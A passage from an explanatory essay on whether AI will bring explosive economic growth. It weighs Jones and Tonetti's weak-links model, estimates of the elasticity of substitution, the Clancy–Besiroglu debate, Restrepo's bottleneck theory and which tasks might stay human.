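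A permanent ceiling therefore implies little about growth over the next few decades. If the economy took 30 years to reach an income 20 times as high, growth would average 10.5% a year, which is within the range that Dario Amodei has forecast. If it took 30 years to reach 3.6 times, growth would average 4.4%. The formula gives the size of the gain but not how long it takes, which depends on how fast machines learn the other tasks and how fast firms adopt them. If nurses and electricians are irreplaceable, growth should slow eventually, but it could still be fast in 2035.

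Long-run growth also depends on whether the human share of tasks stops at 5% or keeps shrinking. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, it shrinks forever without reaching zero, and growth never slows. The same workforce concentrates on ever fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year is enough to keep the economy growing at 2% indefinitely, even after machines do 99.9% of the work. Jones and Tonetti don't think the record of past automation can show which of these futures to expect, so they simulate both, along with full automation, which removes the ceiling.

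### What the ceiling depends on

The most important assumption is that σ is below 1. At exactly 1, making even a single task infinitely productive sends output to infinity. The ceiling is still very high when σ is slightly lower, and at σ = 0.9 infinite cognitive work would multiply output 38 times. The argument that weak links will keep growth modest therefore requires a σ well below 1, and whether the real economy has one is an empirical question.

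The model also has a fixed list of essential tasks. Economies do acquire new kinds of work, such as repairing computers, but Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as new procedures for old tasks. A farmer, for example, tills the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, then with a satellite-guided tractor. They do this because adding an essential task to the list creates another weak link and can lower output, which is an odd way to represent an invention. They also tried a version in which the economy benefits from new varieties of goods. It gave many of the same predictions, but they set it aside because it was much more complicated.

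The model also makes the strong assumption that every task is essential to everything else. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor by someone who heard Jones speak, argues that dementia care and professional sport may well resist automation but aren't needed to expand an industrial empire. How strong this objection is depends on what is being measured. If people spend a growing share of their income on care and sport as other things become cheap, those activities will hold back GDP, which weights everything by what buyers pay, but not the output of steel or computers. The model has a single ceiling for the whole economy, so it cannot describe one part growing quickly while total GDP grows slowly.

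The assumption that everything else stays unchanged deserves at least as much scrutiny, because it ignores what displaced workers do next. In the example of concerts and radios, where σ is zero, the formula gives no gain from infinitely productive radio workers, because extra radios are worthless without extra concerts. Yet consumption in that example nearly doubled, entirely because radio workers became musicians. Elsewhere in their paper, Jones and Tonetti include the increase in output from concentrating labour on fewer tasks, but they leave it out of the formula.

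The estimate for cognitive work depends heavily on whether displaced workers can move into the remaining jobs. Suppose that AI takes over the tasks of half the labour force, and that these workers move into the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there. Each human task then gets twice as much labour. With σ at 0.3, the total gain rises from 19% to about 48%, and with σ at 0.5 it rises from 50% to 100%. The true gain would presumably fall between the lower and higher figures, because not all former accountants will make good electricians and retraining takes years. A shortage of electricians would, however, give many people a reason to train.

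Research effort can also shift to the bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas in reality inventors would have strong incentives to work on them. By the formula, once cognitive work is free, a 20% improvement in everything else raises output by 20%. At σ = 0.3, that is slightly more than the economy gained from making cognitive work infinitely productive.

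Coey also questions the assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. In the model, a better computer doesn't make anyone better at a task that people do without computers. If workers and AI systems do bottleneck tasks together, better AI eases the bottleneck directly. An electrician might rewire a house faster if an AI system reads the plans and locates the old cables. A defender of the model could reply that planning the job and pulling the cable are separate tasks, and that AI has automated only the first. The gain then depends on how much of the electrician's day goes into pulling cable.

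## How good is the evidence that the economy works this way?

The case for modest growth needs σ to be well below 1. No statistical agency publishes σ, so economists have to infer it from how incomes, prices and hiring responded to earlier machines. Most of what they have found is consistent with weak links. There is much less evidence on how strongly weak links constrain growth, and on whether they would do so in the same way when machines can do most of what people do.

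### Two per cent a year since 1870

Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, plots 150 years of American income per person on a ratio scale, where constant growth is a straight line. A line rising 2% a year fits the data closely. Electricity, the combustion engine and semiconductors all arrived during that time without changing the slope. Some inventions also sped up research by giving scientists better tools, as Jones notes in an essay that Conversable Economist quotes, but growth still did not accelerate.

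Weak links would explain this. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy sketched a simple version of the model by Aghion and colleagues. As in their simulation, automation keeps concentrating workers on fewer tasks. In Clancy's version, new ideas also become harder to find, so each task involved in invention needs 1% more hours every year. If machines take over 1% of those tasks a year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%.

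Jones raises another possibility, that growth would have slowed without a major new technology every few decades. He estimates that only 0.3 points of the 2% growth since the 1950s came from a growing population, the only lasting source of growth in his theory. Rising research effort added 0.7 points, more schooling 0.5, better use of people's talents and other resources 0.3, and a larger share of people in work 0.2. None of these four can rise forever. By the 2010s, chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep doubling the density of their chips. If growth would otherwise have slowed, computers may have added a lot to it without changing its long-run trend.

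Tamay Besiroglu, the AI researcher on the other side of the debate, thinks electricity and computers left the growth rate unchanged because they could not replace human labor in general. In Besiroglu's preferred theory, growth depends on how many people are producing ideas, and birth rates limit that number. AI that could replace inventors would remove that limit. All these explanations fit the same steady growth in the past but imply different futures, so past growth alone can't support a forecast of slow growth.

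Jones often points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. This comparison has a similar weakness, because a model without weak links would not predict such a large gain either. If σ were exactly 1 and computers always earned 3% of income, a 100-million-fold increase in computing would raise output by only about 74%. The change in computers' share of income over time is better evidence about σ.

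### What computers earn

When something becomes cheaper, its share of income falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti therefore track the share of private business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has fallen to 3.0% since 2000. Firms have far more computing power now than in 2000, but the price of computing fell faster than their use of it grew.

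This is probably the best piece of evidence for weak links, because it concerns the technology most like AI and needs little modelling. But the share's rise in the late 1990s complicates the interpretation. New tasks for computers raise the share even as cheaper computing lowers it, so the fall since 2000 reflects both a low σ and a limited flow of new tasks. AI could increase that flow. The figures come from data the Bureau of Labor Statistics released in December 2024, too early to show much of AI's effect.

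### How easily firms replace workers with machines

A much larger literature estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how far firms shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which would mean that bottlenecks hold back growth only weakly. They attribute the high average to publication bias, to comparing countries, and to leaving out the equation for how much capital firms choose to use. They estimate that the average would be 0.3 for studies without these problems.

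*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) builds its estimate from individual American factories. It combines the changes each plant makes to its mix of workers and machines with the movement of production between plants that use different mixes, and arrives at 0.5–0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Jones and Tonetti report a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of 0.4–0.5.

Jones and Tonetti treat all of these figures as upper bounds on σ. Suppose wages rise at a hotel. If people and machines keep the same tasks, the hotel can only shift a little towards services that need less labour, by an amount that depends on σ. But the hotel can also move a task from people to machines by installing check-in kiosks. Researchers observe both responses together, so the elasticity they measure is higher than σ.

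The reasoning is sound within the model, but it doesn't establish that σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. If the corrected average of 0.3 is an upper bound, σ should be lower, while Oberfield and Raval's range extends to 0.7. The draft that Bayesian Investor discussed in July 2026 used 0.2. Infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 19% if σ is 0.3, but would multiply it by 2.6 if σ is 0.7.

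The same uncertainty affects the debate with Besiroglu, who thinks automation could raise output ten to a hundred times even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. Suppose that, in the model of Aghion and colleagues, people start out doing every task. Machines then become able to do unlimited amounts of three quarters of the tasks, and all the displaced workers move to the remaining quarter. Output rises about sevenfold if σ is 0.3, tenfold if it is 0.4 and a hundredfold if it is 0.7. The published estimates are upper bounds that allow the values Besiroglu needs but don't favour them.

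A harder problem is that every estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour comes from machines that could do only part of the work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) points out that automation could be a perfect substitute for labour only if the elasticity were far above existing estimates. Those estimates are a fair description of looms, lorries and spreadsheets. In a task-based model, though, the elasticity between capital and labour depends on which tasks machines can do. Under full automation, machines and people become perfect substitutes whatever the value of σ, the elasticity between tasks. A low elasticity in the past therefore can't show that AI will be a poor substitute for people.

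Economists can answer that their forecasts depend on σ, which describes how tasks combine, regardless of who does them. A house needs both wiring and a roof whether people or robots install them. Bayesian Investor replies that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so the debate should be about how soon that happens. On this view, AI became a general-purpose learner only about a decade ago, and Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the change.

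Clancy doubts that replacing mental work is so different from earlier automation. Machines replaced dockers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, but those workers moved to other jobs and growth stayed steady. Besiroglu answers that each earlier machine automated a small part of production and required expensive changes everywhere else, whereas AI that could do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once, with less reorganisation. This answer is persuasive only for AI that capable, and he and Clancy had agreed to discuss systems able to do most or all human work.

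### Uneven progress and the whole economy

The economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on American industries between 1948 and 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). In stagnant industries, prices rose faster and output grew more slowly than elsewhere. As these industries' share of the economy grew, they pulled down overall productivity growth. This is good evidence that cost disease gradually drags on growth, but not that it imposes a ceiling.

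Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson came closer to testing bottlenecks directly in *Bottlenecks* (2023). They found that an industry's productivity grew more slowly when productivity growth was more uneven among its suppliers. A carmaker with much better electronics, for example, might have to wait for better batteries before it could redesign the car. They estimated that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if the unevenness had stayed at its 1977–87 level.

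This result supports the general idea that inputs that improve slowly hold back those that improve quickly. But it is a statistical association across industries, and something else may have both made suppliers' technological progress more uneven and slowed growth. It also concerns suppliers' technology, so it offers little support for the narrower prediction that tasks only people can do will limit growth.

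### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti use historical data in another way, to estimate how much of past growth depended on automation. They split TFP growth into the part due to machines getting better and the part due to everything else. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the calculation has four steps:

1. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
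2. Some of that growth occurred because machines took over tasks, leaving workers to concentrate on fewer of them. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this adds x/(1 − σ) to growth. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4 points.
3. The difference, about −0.1%, is the combined contribution of people getting better at their tasks and of general progress that helps people and machines alike. It is roughly nothing.
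4. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so the faster improvement of machines must account for about 1.3 points. The model weights that improvement by capital's share of income, which averaged 35%. On unrounded figures, machines must therefore have improved 3.6 points a year faster than people.

The finding that people hardly improved is less surprising given that the official figures already exclude gains from longer schooling. The finding also depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as inverting a matrix, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If the assumption holds, people and general progress contributed at most −0.1%, and machines' lead was at least 3.6 percentage points.

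Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. Falling prices for the work machines already did would have cut capital's share of income almost to zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42%. With capital's share so small, further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth, and private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth over the period.

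The same exercise removes 28% of farming's growth. Among industries whose data start in 1987, it removes 57% in car manufacturing, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computers. These losses are smaller partly because the freeze comes later, which leaves less time to lose growth.

The 87% also depends on what counts as automation. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing, and the gain comes as the machine keeps improving. If only the switch counted, automation would contribute nothing to growth. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth came from new companies. The answer is nearly all of it if everything Apple and Google did after their founding counts, and very little if only their first year does.

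They also assume that machines would have improved just as fast without new uses, although they expect that research effort would in fact have shifted. The exercise takes σ as given, so it shows how much automation would have mattered if weak-link effects are strong, but not whether they are strong.

### Dating automation with ChatGPT

The least certain number in the calculation is x, because official statistics do not record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago. They then asked what percentage of each task machines were doing in each of several years, a decade apart. They averaged these percentages, weighting tasks equally, to get the share automated in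 each year, and calculated x from how fast that share rose.

The instructions that Jones and Tonetti print for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

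In the March version, they test how much their results for private business depend on σ and on the automation rate:

| Assumptions | Gain from people and general progress, points a year (at most) | Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least) | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (their main case) | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
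| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1 | 0.1 | Not given |

Halving the automation rate almost eliminates the lead of machines over people. But if machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, as ChatGPT estimated, halving the rate would lower their 2023 share only from 81% to about 64%. Careful historians could easily disagree by that much, since tasks have no natural boundaries. Dividing management into ten tasks, for example, would produce a lower figure than counting it as one.

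The figure of 0.1 in the last row is a lower bound, so machines may still have improved faster than people, even though the method could no longer show it. There are other reasons to think that machines improve faster, above all the history of computer chips, but the estimate of how much faster is much less certain.

The row for σ = 0.5 has a different problem. It implies that people got worse at their tasks, or that general productivity fell, by at least 0.9% a year for seven decades. That could be a reason to prefer a lower σ, but slower automation would also resolve the problem. With σ at 0.5 and automation at half the estimated speed, the same arithmetic gives a quite believable gain from people and general progress of about 0.6–0.8% a year. The data therefore can't distinguish a low σ with fast automation from a higher σ with slow automation, and which combination is right affects how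 much AI could add to growth.

The numbers have also changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at 5 points or more and found that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. A summary of their February seminar put automation's contribution to growth at "around half", and the March draft put it at 87%. Both drafts include a warning that the numbers may change. The qualitative conclusion has stayed the same, but the 87% is best treated as an early estimate.

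### Growth has accelerated before

The record of steady 2% growth begins around 1870, after the Industrial Revolution had produced one of the largest accelerations in economic history. Besiroglu points out that growth is much faster today than it was before then, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers who preceded them. On that longer view, a tenfold acceleration has happened before. Kremer, the economist who developed the O-ring theory, favours an account of long-run growth in which population and output accelerated together, because more people produced more ideas and more output fed more people.

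These accelerations are compatible with the weak-links account, because Clancy's sketch also allows growth to take off if automation becomes much faster or if machines come to do every task. But they weaken the inference from a century and a half of steady growth that growth will stay steady. Jones wouldn't dispute this, since in his 2026 essay he calls an acceleration from AI "distinctly possible".

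Clancy accepts that past accelerations in growth are a reason to take explosive growth seriously, but he has two doubts. Economists don't usually attribute those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence, so the accelerations are imperfect precedents for AI. And the later industrial revolutions, in electricity, chemicals and computing, barely show up on a chart of growth. Over the same period Americans grew richer, wages rose and research spending increased, which all strengthened the incentive to automate the remaining work, but growth still didn't rise.

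Clancy's second reason is the stronger one because it concerns modern economies that were already automating. But it doesn't settle whether AI will resemble electricity, which changed what workers did, or the spread of farming, which changed how many people could work and invent. If AI systems can do the work of people, firms could add workers by buying chips. Given the kind of AI they had agreed to discuss, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth lasting at least a decade at 10–20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

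The other historical exception is catch-up growth. Besiroglu notes that China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea all reached double-digit growth rates. Clancy replies that such cases are rare, that they only approach explosive growth, and that an influx of intelligence didn't cause them either. These countries could also import machines and methods that richer countries had already invented, whereas a country at the technological frontier has to wait for new ideas. The constraint may also have been looser there, since Oberfield and Raval found in the 2014 version of their study that capital and labour substitute for each other much more easily in less-developed countries.

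Catch-up growth shows that a country can build factories, ports and power stations, and move millions of workers into new jobs, fast enough to grow by 10% a year. The need to build and reorganise therefore doesn't by itself limit every economy to 2% growth. If AI produced inventions much faster than firms could put them to use, rich countries would have a backlog of inventions to adopt, much as South Korea once had a backlog of foreign technology.

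## What happens if AI can do the bottleneck tasks too?

The weak-links models have a ceiling because some essential tasks need people. If machines could do those tasks too, the ceiling would disappear. This is the main objection to the bottleneck argument, and writers who expect gradual change often acknowledge it only briefly. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist, grants that the gains could be very large if machines produced everything at almost no cost, but he finds that "hard to imagine" because AI won't create land or natural resources, and organisations and politics also have to change. Scarce land would limit a fully automated economy too, but it is no reason to think that robots will never do tasks such as rewiring a house.

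### An economy that runs on machines alone

At present, a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less out of each one, because it runs short of workers. If machines can do every task, including the workers' tasks, doubling the machines doubles output. Output is then proportional to capital, and the economy can grow by reinvestment alone, without more people or new inventions. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the textbook result for such an economy. With depreciation added, it is

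growth = investment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The investment rate is the share of output that goes into new machines and buildings. Depreciation is the share of existing ones that wear out each year.

In the calibration that Jones and Tonetti use, investment is 20% of output and the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, so the economy produces 40 cents a year for each dollar of capital. New investment then adds 8% to the capital stock each year (20% × 0.4), depreciation removes 5%, and the economy grows by 3%. That is no faster than the growth they start from, about 2% per person plus 1% for population. If each dollar of capital produced $1.60 a year instead, the same investment would give growth of 27%.

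| Output per unit of capital | Growth with 20% investment | Growth with 40% investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 27% |
| 1.6 | 27% | 59% |

So full automation produces explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they make. Even the ratio of 0.4 comes from an economy where people do much of the work, and machines working alone would first have to reach that ratio.

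Machines improve, however, and under full automation every improvement raises output directly. Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business imply that machines get better at a given task by about 4.1% a year. Adding this to the 3% gives initial growth of about 7%, and the ratio would climb from 0.4 to 1.6 in 34 years. If machines improved by 10% a year, as the figures imply for the computer industry, the climb would take 14 years. Growth keeps rising in both cases because each year's investment buys better machines than the previous year's.

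A machine can have the ability to do a job long before it is cheaper than a worker. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which robots could replace people from the beginning but at first cost too much. Output grows by 4.3% a year until robots become cheaper than workers, then by 45% a year. Hanson assumes that the cost of a given amount of machine capacity halves every two years, so growth jumps because of the falling cost, even though the robots gain no new abilities.

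"Every task" also has to include making the machines. In a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, which Trammell and Korinek also review, robots can replace people perfectly in making ordinary goods, but people still have to help build the robots. The number of builders then limits the number of robots, and output rises to a higher ceiling and stops growing. Growth continues indefinitely only if an extra unit of robot work in the robot factory yields more than one unit of robot work. For example, robots can multiply if 100 units of work there yield 110, but cannot sustain themselves if they yield 90. An AI system that did every office job but could not help build or repair machinery would therefore leave a human bottleneck in place.

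### When the human share shrinks but never reaches zero

Jones and Tonetti also consider a case between the permanent ceiling and full automation. Machines eventually learn to do every task, but at any given time some tasks are still left for people. They construct examples in which growth becomes explosive and others in which it stays finite. In the version they simulate, capital's share of income settles at about 36%, so workers still receive nearly two thirds of income while doing a share of the tasks that shrinks toward zero.

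Growth then depends on how quickly the share of tasks done by people shrinks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. By the formula in their growth accounting, with σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 20% each year. At that pace, the human share of tasks would fall from 19% to roughly 0.2% in 20 years. People would still be essential throughout this period of explosive growth.

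Whether a few human tasks remain or none do therefore matters less over a decade or two than the speed of automation. Growth figures also can't be used to predict which will happen, since the three cases follow almost the same path for decades in Jones and Tonetti's simulation of continued historical trends.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to replace people broadly could plausibly bring growth of 30% a year. They reason that firms can buy more machines, but investment can't enlarge the adult population within a few years. AI workers would let investment increase labour too.

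That matters partly because any number of workers can use the same invention at once, so an economy that doubles its workers, machines and research more than doubles its output. The extra output can be invested in more AI workers and more research, and growth accelerates. This effect weakens as new ideas get harder to find. Using an estimate of how fast that happens in American research, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth still accelerates if doubling all the inputs that investment can increase raises output by more than about 60%.

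Explosive growth could also come without any new inventions, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth passes 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. If s is 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that enough computing to match a human brain also cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so the condition was only just met. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, the condition would not have been met, but at the rate chip prices were falling, they would make up the difference in about eight years.

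The calculation leaves out robot bodies, and the paper mentions industrial welding robots at about $100,000 each. That is well over the limit, which is about $40,000 even with investment at 40% of output. A robot that works around the clock could do several people's jobs, which would lower the cost per worker. But the argument is clearly stronger for office work than for plumbing.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens if people keep some tasks permanently. They suppose that machines do unlimited amounts of everything else and that all workers move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by these factors:

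| Share of tasks still human | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 | 36,000 |
| 10% | 32 | 3,200 |
| 25% | 8 | 128 |

They consider the σ = 0.33 column pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti would consider it about right, because they treat most published estimates of σ as upper bounds.

These factors are probably too high for today's economy, because they assume that people start out doing every task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do 81% of tasks, and workers have already moved into the other 19%. If the remaining tasks cost about the same as each other, cutting people's share of tasks from 19% to 5% would multiply output by about 10 at σ = 0.33, instead of 89. A tenfold increase would still be explosive growth if it happened within nine years, but over 30 years it would be 8% a year.

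A long delay between automating the first tasks and the last could keep growth below 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the longest plausible delay is about 30 to 40 years, based on estimates of how much more computing power full automation would need than the first economically important AI. They add that when σ is low, the last tasks bring most of the gain, so steady automation would produce slow growth for a long time and then very fast growth. If they are right, several years of ordinary growth after powerful AI arrives would be weak evidence against explosive growth later.

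In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments," Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI that can do nearly all work arrives, and they call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. They find none of nine objections likely to block it, but concede that the objections could be more serious in combination. Several depend on a low elasticity of substitution (σ), so if one holds, others probably do too.

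### Can a bottleneck attract its own solution?

Coey objects to Jones and Tonetti that bottleneck tasks are expensive, which gives inventors a reason to automate them. The firm that automated the last human tasks would collect a large share of the economy's spending. But Clancy points out that rising wages have rewarded automation for 150 years without raising growth, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. A large reward makes researchers try harder, but they also need methods that can solve the problem.

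Coey suggests modelling AI as a separate stock of digital workers, which grows as firms invest in it and can do tasks alongside people and ordinary machines. Coey argues that AI already looks roughly like this in software engineering. Digital workers could relieve the main drag on growth in the model, the slow growth of human labour, but the effect depends on which tasks they can do. The economy reaches full automation if they can do every task at a reasonable cost, but if some tasks, such as calming a confused patient at night, still need people, digital workers improve the tasks already automated, as other machines do.

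Coey also raises two objections about research. Jones and Tonetti don't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so their model cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research. They also use past data to estimate how hard it is to find ideas, whereas AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model".

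*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) offers a different model, in which doing a task generates data that makes machines better at it, so workers train their own replacements. In this model, automation can outpace the Baumol effect when tasks are poor substitutes (σ below 1) and bottlenecks bind, because the economy has to keep doing the tasks that machines do badly, which generates the data machines need to improve. If tasks were easy to substitute, firms could concentrate on what machines already did well, and people might keep doing some tasks forever.

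Farboodi and colleagues find that automation of the last tasks is slow if the amount of capital is fixed. The human share of tasks declines as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For example, a share that halved between year 10 and year 20 might not halve again until year 40, and then not until year 80. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply. If firms can accumulate capital, the model produces explosive growth, while wages stagnate in the long run.

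This mathematical result gives no dates, and it assumes that every task produces data a machine can learn from. Ramani and Wang's point about unwritten knowledge casts doubt on that assumption. A bank's call transcripts record most of what happened on the call, but a kindergarten teacher's day leaves almost no record. Farboodi and colleagues note that companies are increasingly trying to collect such data at work, which would make the assumption more realistic over time.

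### Work that growth can do without

The weak-links model treats every task as essential. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops that assumption and divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that hospitality, the arts, design and perhaps academic economics are supplementary, since people would regret having less of them but would not see it as a crisis.

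Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, so that enough computing power can do any kind of work, and that computing power grows without limit. He proves that machines eventually work on every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them on some. If people alone did an essential task, its output would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and shifting some computing power to that task would raise total output. Once machines work on all the bottlenecks, output grows as fast as computing power, or somewhat faster if AI also does research. In that case, using Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of research difficulty, output would grow about 26% a year if computing power grew 20% a year. Growth does not accelerate without limit, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given.

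Baumol's effect also eventually stops in his model. Suppose that the computing needed to replace one therapist could produce $300,000 worth of other goods a year. No therapist could then earn more than $300,000, because the machine would be cheaper. The musicians' wage, which rises forever with productivity elsewhere in Baumol's model, stops rising in Restrepo's when it reaches the cost of replacing them with machines. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, even though wages as a whole are higher than before AGI. Under the permanent weak links of Jones and Tonetti, labour's share instead rises towards 100%, and the outcomes differ only because machines can do the essential tasks in Restrepo's model but not in theirs.

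Some supplementary work may never be worth automating. Fortune (2026) reported this as good news of a kind for workers, whose jobs may survive because they matter too little to replace. Millions of people could therefore stay in familiar jobs even if the economy were growing fast, because the growth could come from data centres, laboratories and power stations while restaurants carried on much as before.

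In a published comment, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that some human work has no machine equivalent, such as that of athletes, whose human struggle is what spectators value. They think this need not stop growth, since AI only has to do enough tasks for output to keep rising. They are more worried that people's tastes change as they grow richer, shifting spending towards health care, education and entertainment. Restrepo's equations don't allow for this shift. A service that looks supplementary at today's incomes could take up much of a richer society's budget.

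The weakest part of Restrepo's argument is its assumption that AI can do all essential work and that computing will be abundant. His paper is a good answer to anyone who thinks that bottlenecks must bind even under full automation, but it gives no reason to think full automation is more likely.

### Which tasks might stay human, and for how long?

People may keep a task because machines can't do it, because customers prefer a person, or because a law or custom forbids using a machine. The table sorts by these reasons the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for at least several decades, plus one from radiology. Several tasks belong in more than one group.

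| Task | What keeps it human | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring a renovated building | Ability, and in places a licence | A cheap and dexterous robot |
| Helping a patient with dementia through a confused night | Ability and preference | A robot that families trust |
| Running a kindergarten classroom | Ability, preference and permission | New rules as well as better machines |
| Negotiating a delicate business deal | Mostly preference | Clients who trust AI to speak for them |
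| Playing professional sport | Preference | A change in what spectators enjoy |
| Signing off a medical scan | Largely permission | New rules on who is responsible |

The best reason to expect a long-lasting limit on AI's abilities is Moravec's paradox, which is that seeing, moving and handling objects are easy for people but hard to build into machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this to Restrepo's equations. In this model, if no amount of computing can do some essential physical task, labour keeps a positive share of income indefinitely. In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing as mental work, and machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

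The 92-year figure depends on that ten-million-fold gap, but the estimates Bara cites are consistent with a gap as small as a hundredfold. With a hundredfold gap, machines would take over physical work after about 35 years by the same arithmetic. Bara's example sets σ at 1, so the economy grows at about 10% a year while people still do all the physical work. The example therefore supports the claim that workers could keep a share of income, but not the claim that growth would be slow.

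The claim that AI could never do the bottleneck tasks is hard to defend. People already do them with a brain and body that run on food, so no law of nature prevents a machine from doing them. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about the brain, which needs little energy and data. Even so, they count the difficulty of general-purpose robotics among the more compelling reasons why explosive growth might not happen.

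In mid-2026 no robot could do general physical work as well as a typical person, and people disagreed about how soon one would. Bayesian Investor expects it around 2030, and reads Jones's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can already learn and mainly needs more data and computing, and that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. The post cites two projects from 2024. In Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed, two-armed robots learned to tie shoelaces and hang up shirts, and the start-up Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on chores such as folding laundry. These are advances in dexterity, but the robots learned particular jobs from many human demonstrations, which is some way from being able to rewire an old house. The 2030 date also assumes that physical skills will improve as fast as mental ones have, which Moravec's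 paradox gives reason to doubt.

Limits on mental tasks have proved much less durable. In 2025 Thompson and colleagues cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, as a domain where progress might need vastly more computing. The best AI score was then 16%, against a human average of about 60%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Jones gives deciding which hypothesis to test as an example of what people must still do, but that is also mental work, so it is a doubtful example of a lasting bottleneck.

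People may keep jobs that AI can do if employing them is cheaper. A study cited by Thompson and colleagues estimated that, for many tasks computer vision could already automate, employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This cost advantage shrinks as automation gets cheaper, and it shrinks faster if one general system can do many small jobs that were never worth building a separate system for.

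Even if AI can do every task, demand could continue for relational goods, which people value partly because a person provides them. Computers have played better chess than any person for decades, and people still pay to watch human champions. But buyers often care more about the result than about who provides it. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. Many wouldn't, which suggests that a preference for people will protect human jobs in sport and live music better than in diagnosis. Therapy, teaching and care of the elderly fall somewhere in between, and tastes there may change as people get used to machines.

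How much this would slow growth depends on the share of spending that goes to goods and services that people prefer humans to provide. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5–10% of tasks is realistic, which by their calculation leaves ample room for explosive growth. If people spent most of a much larger income on one another's company, measured GDP would grow slowly even if robots were very capable. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively, since none of them depends on customers preferring human service.

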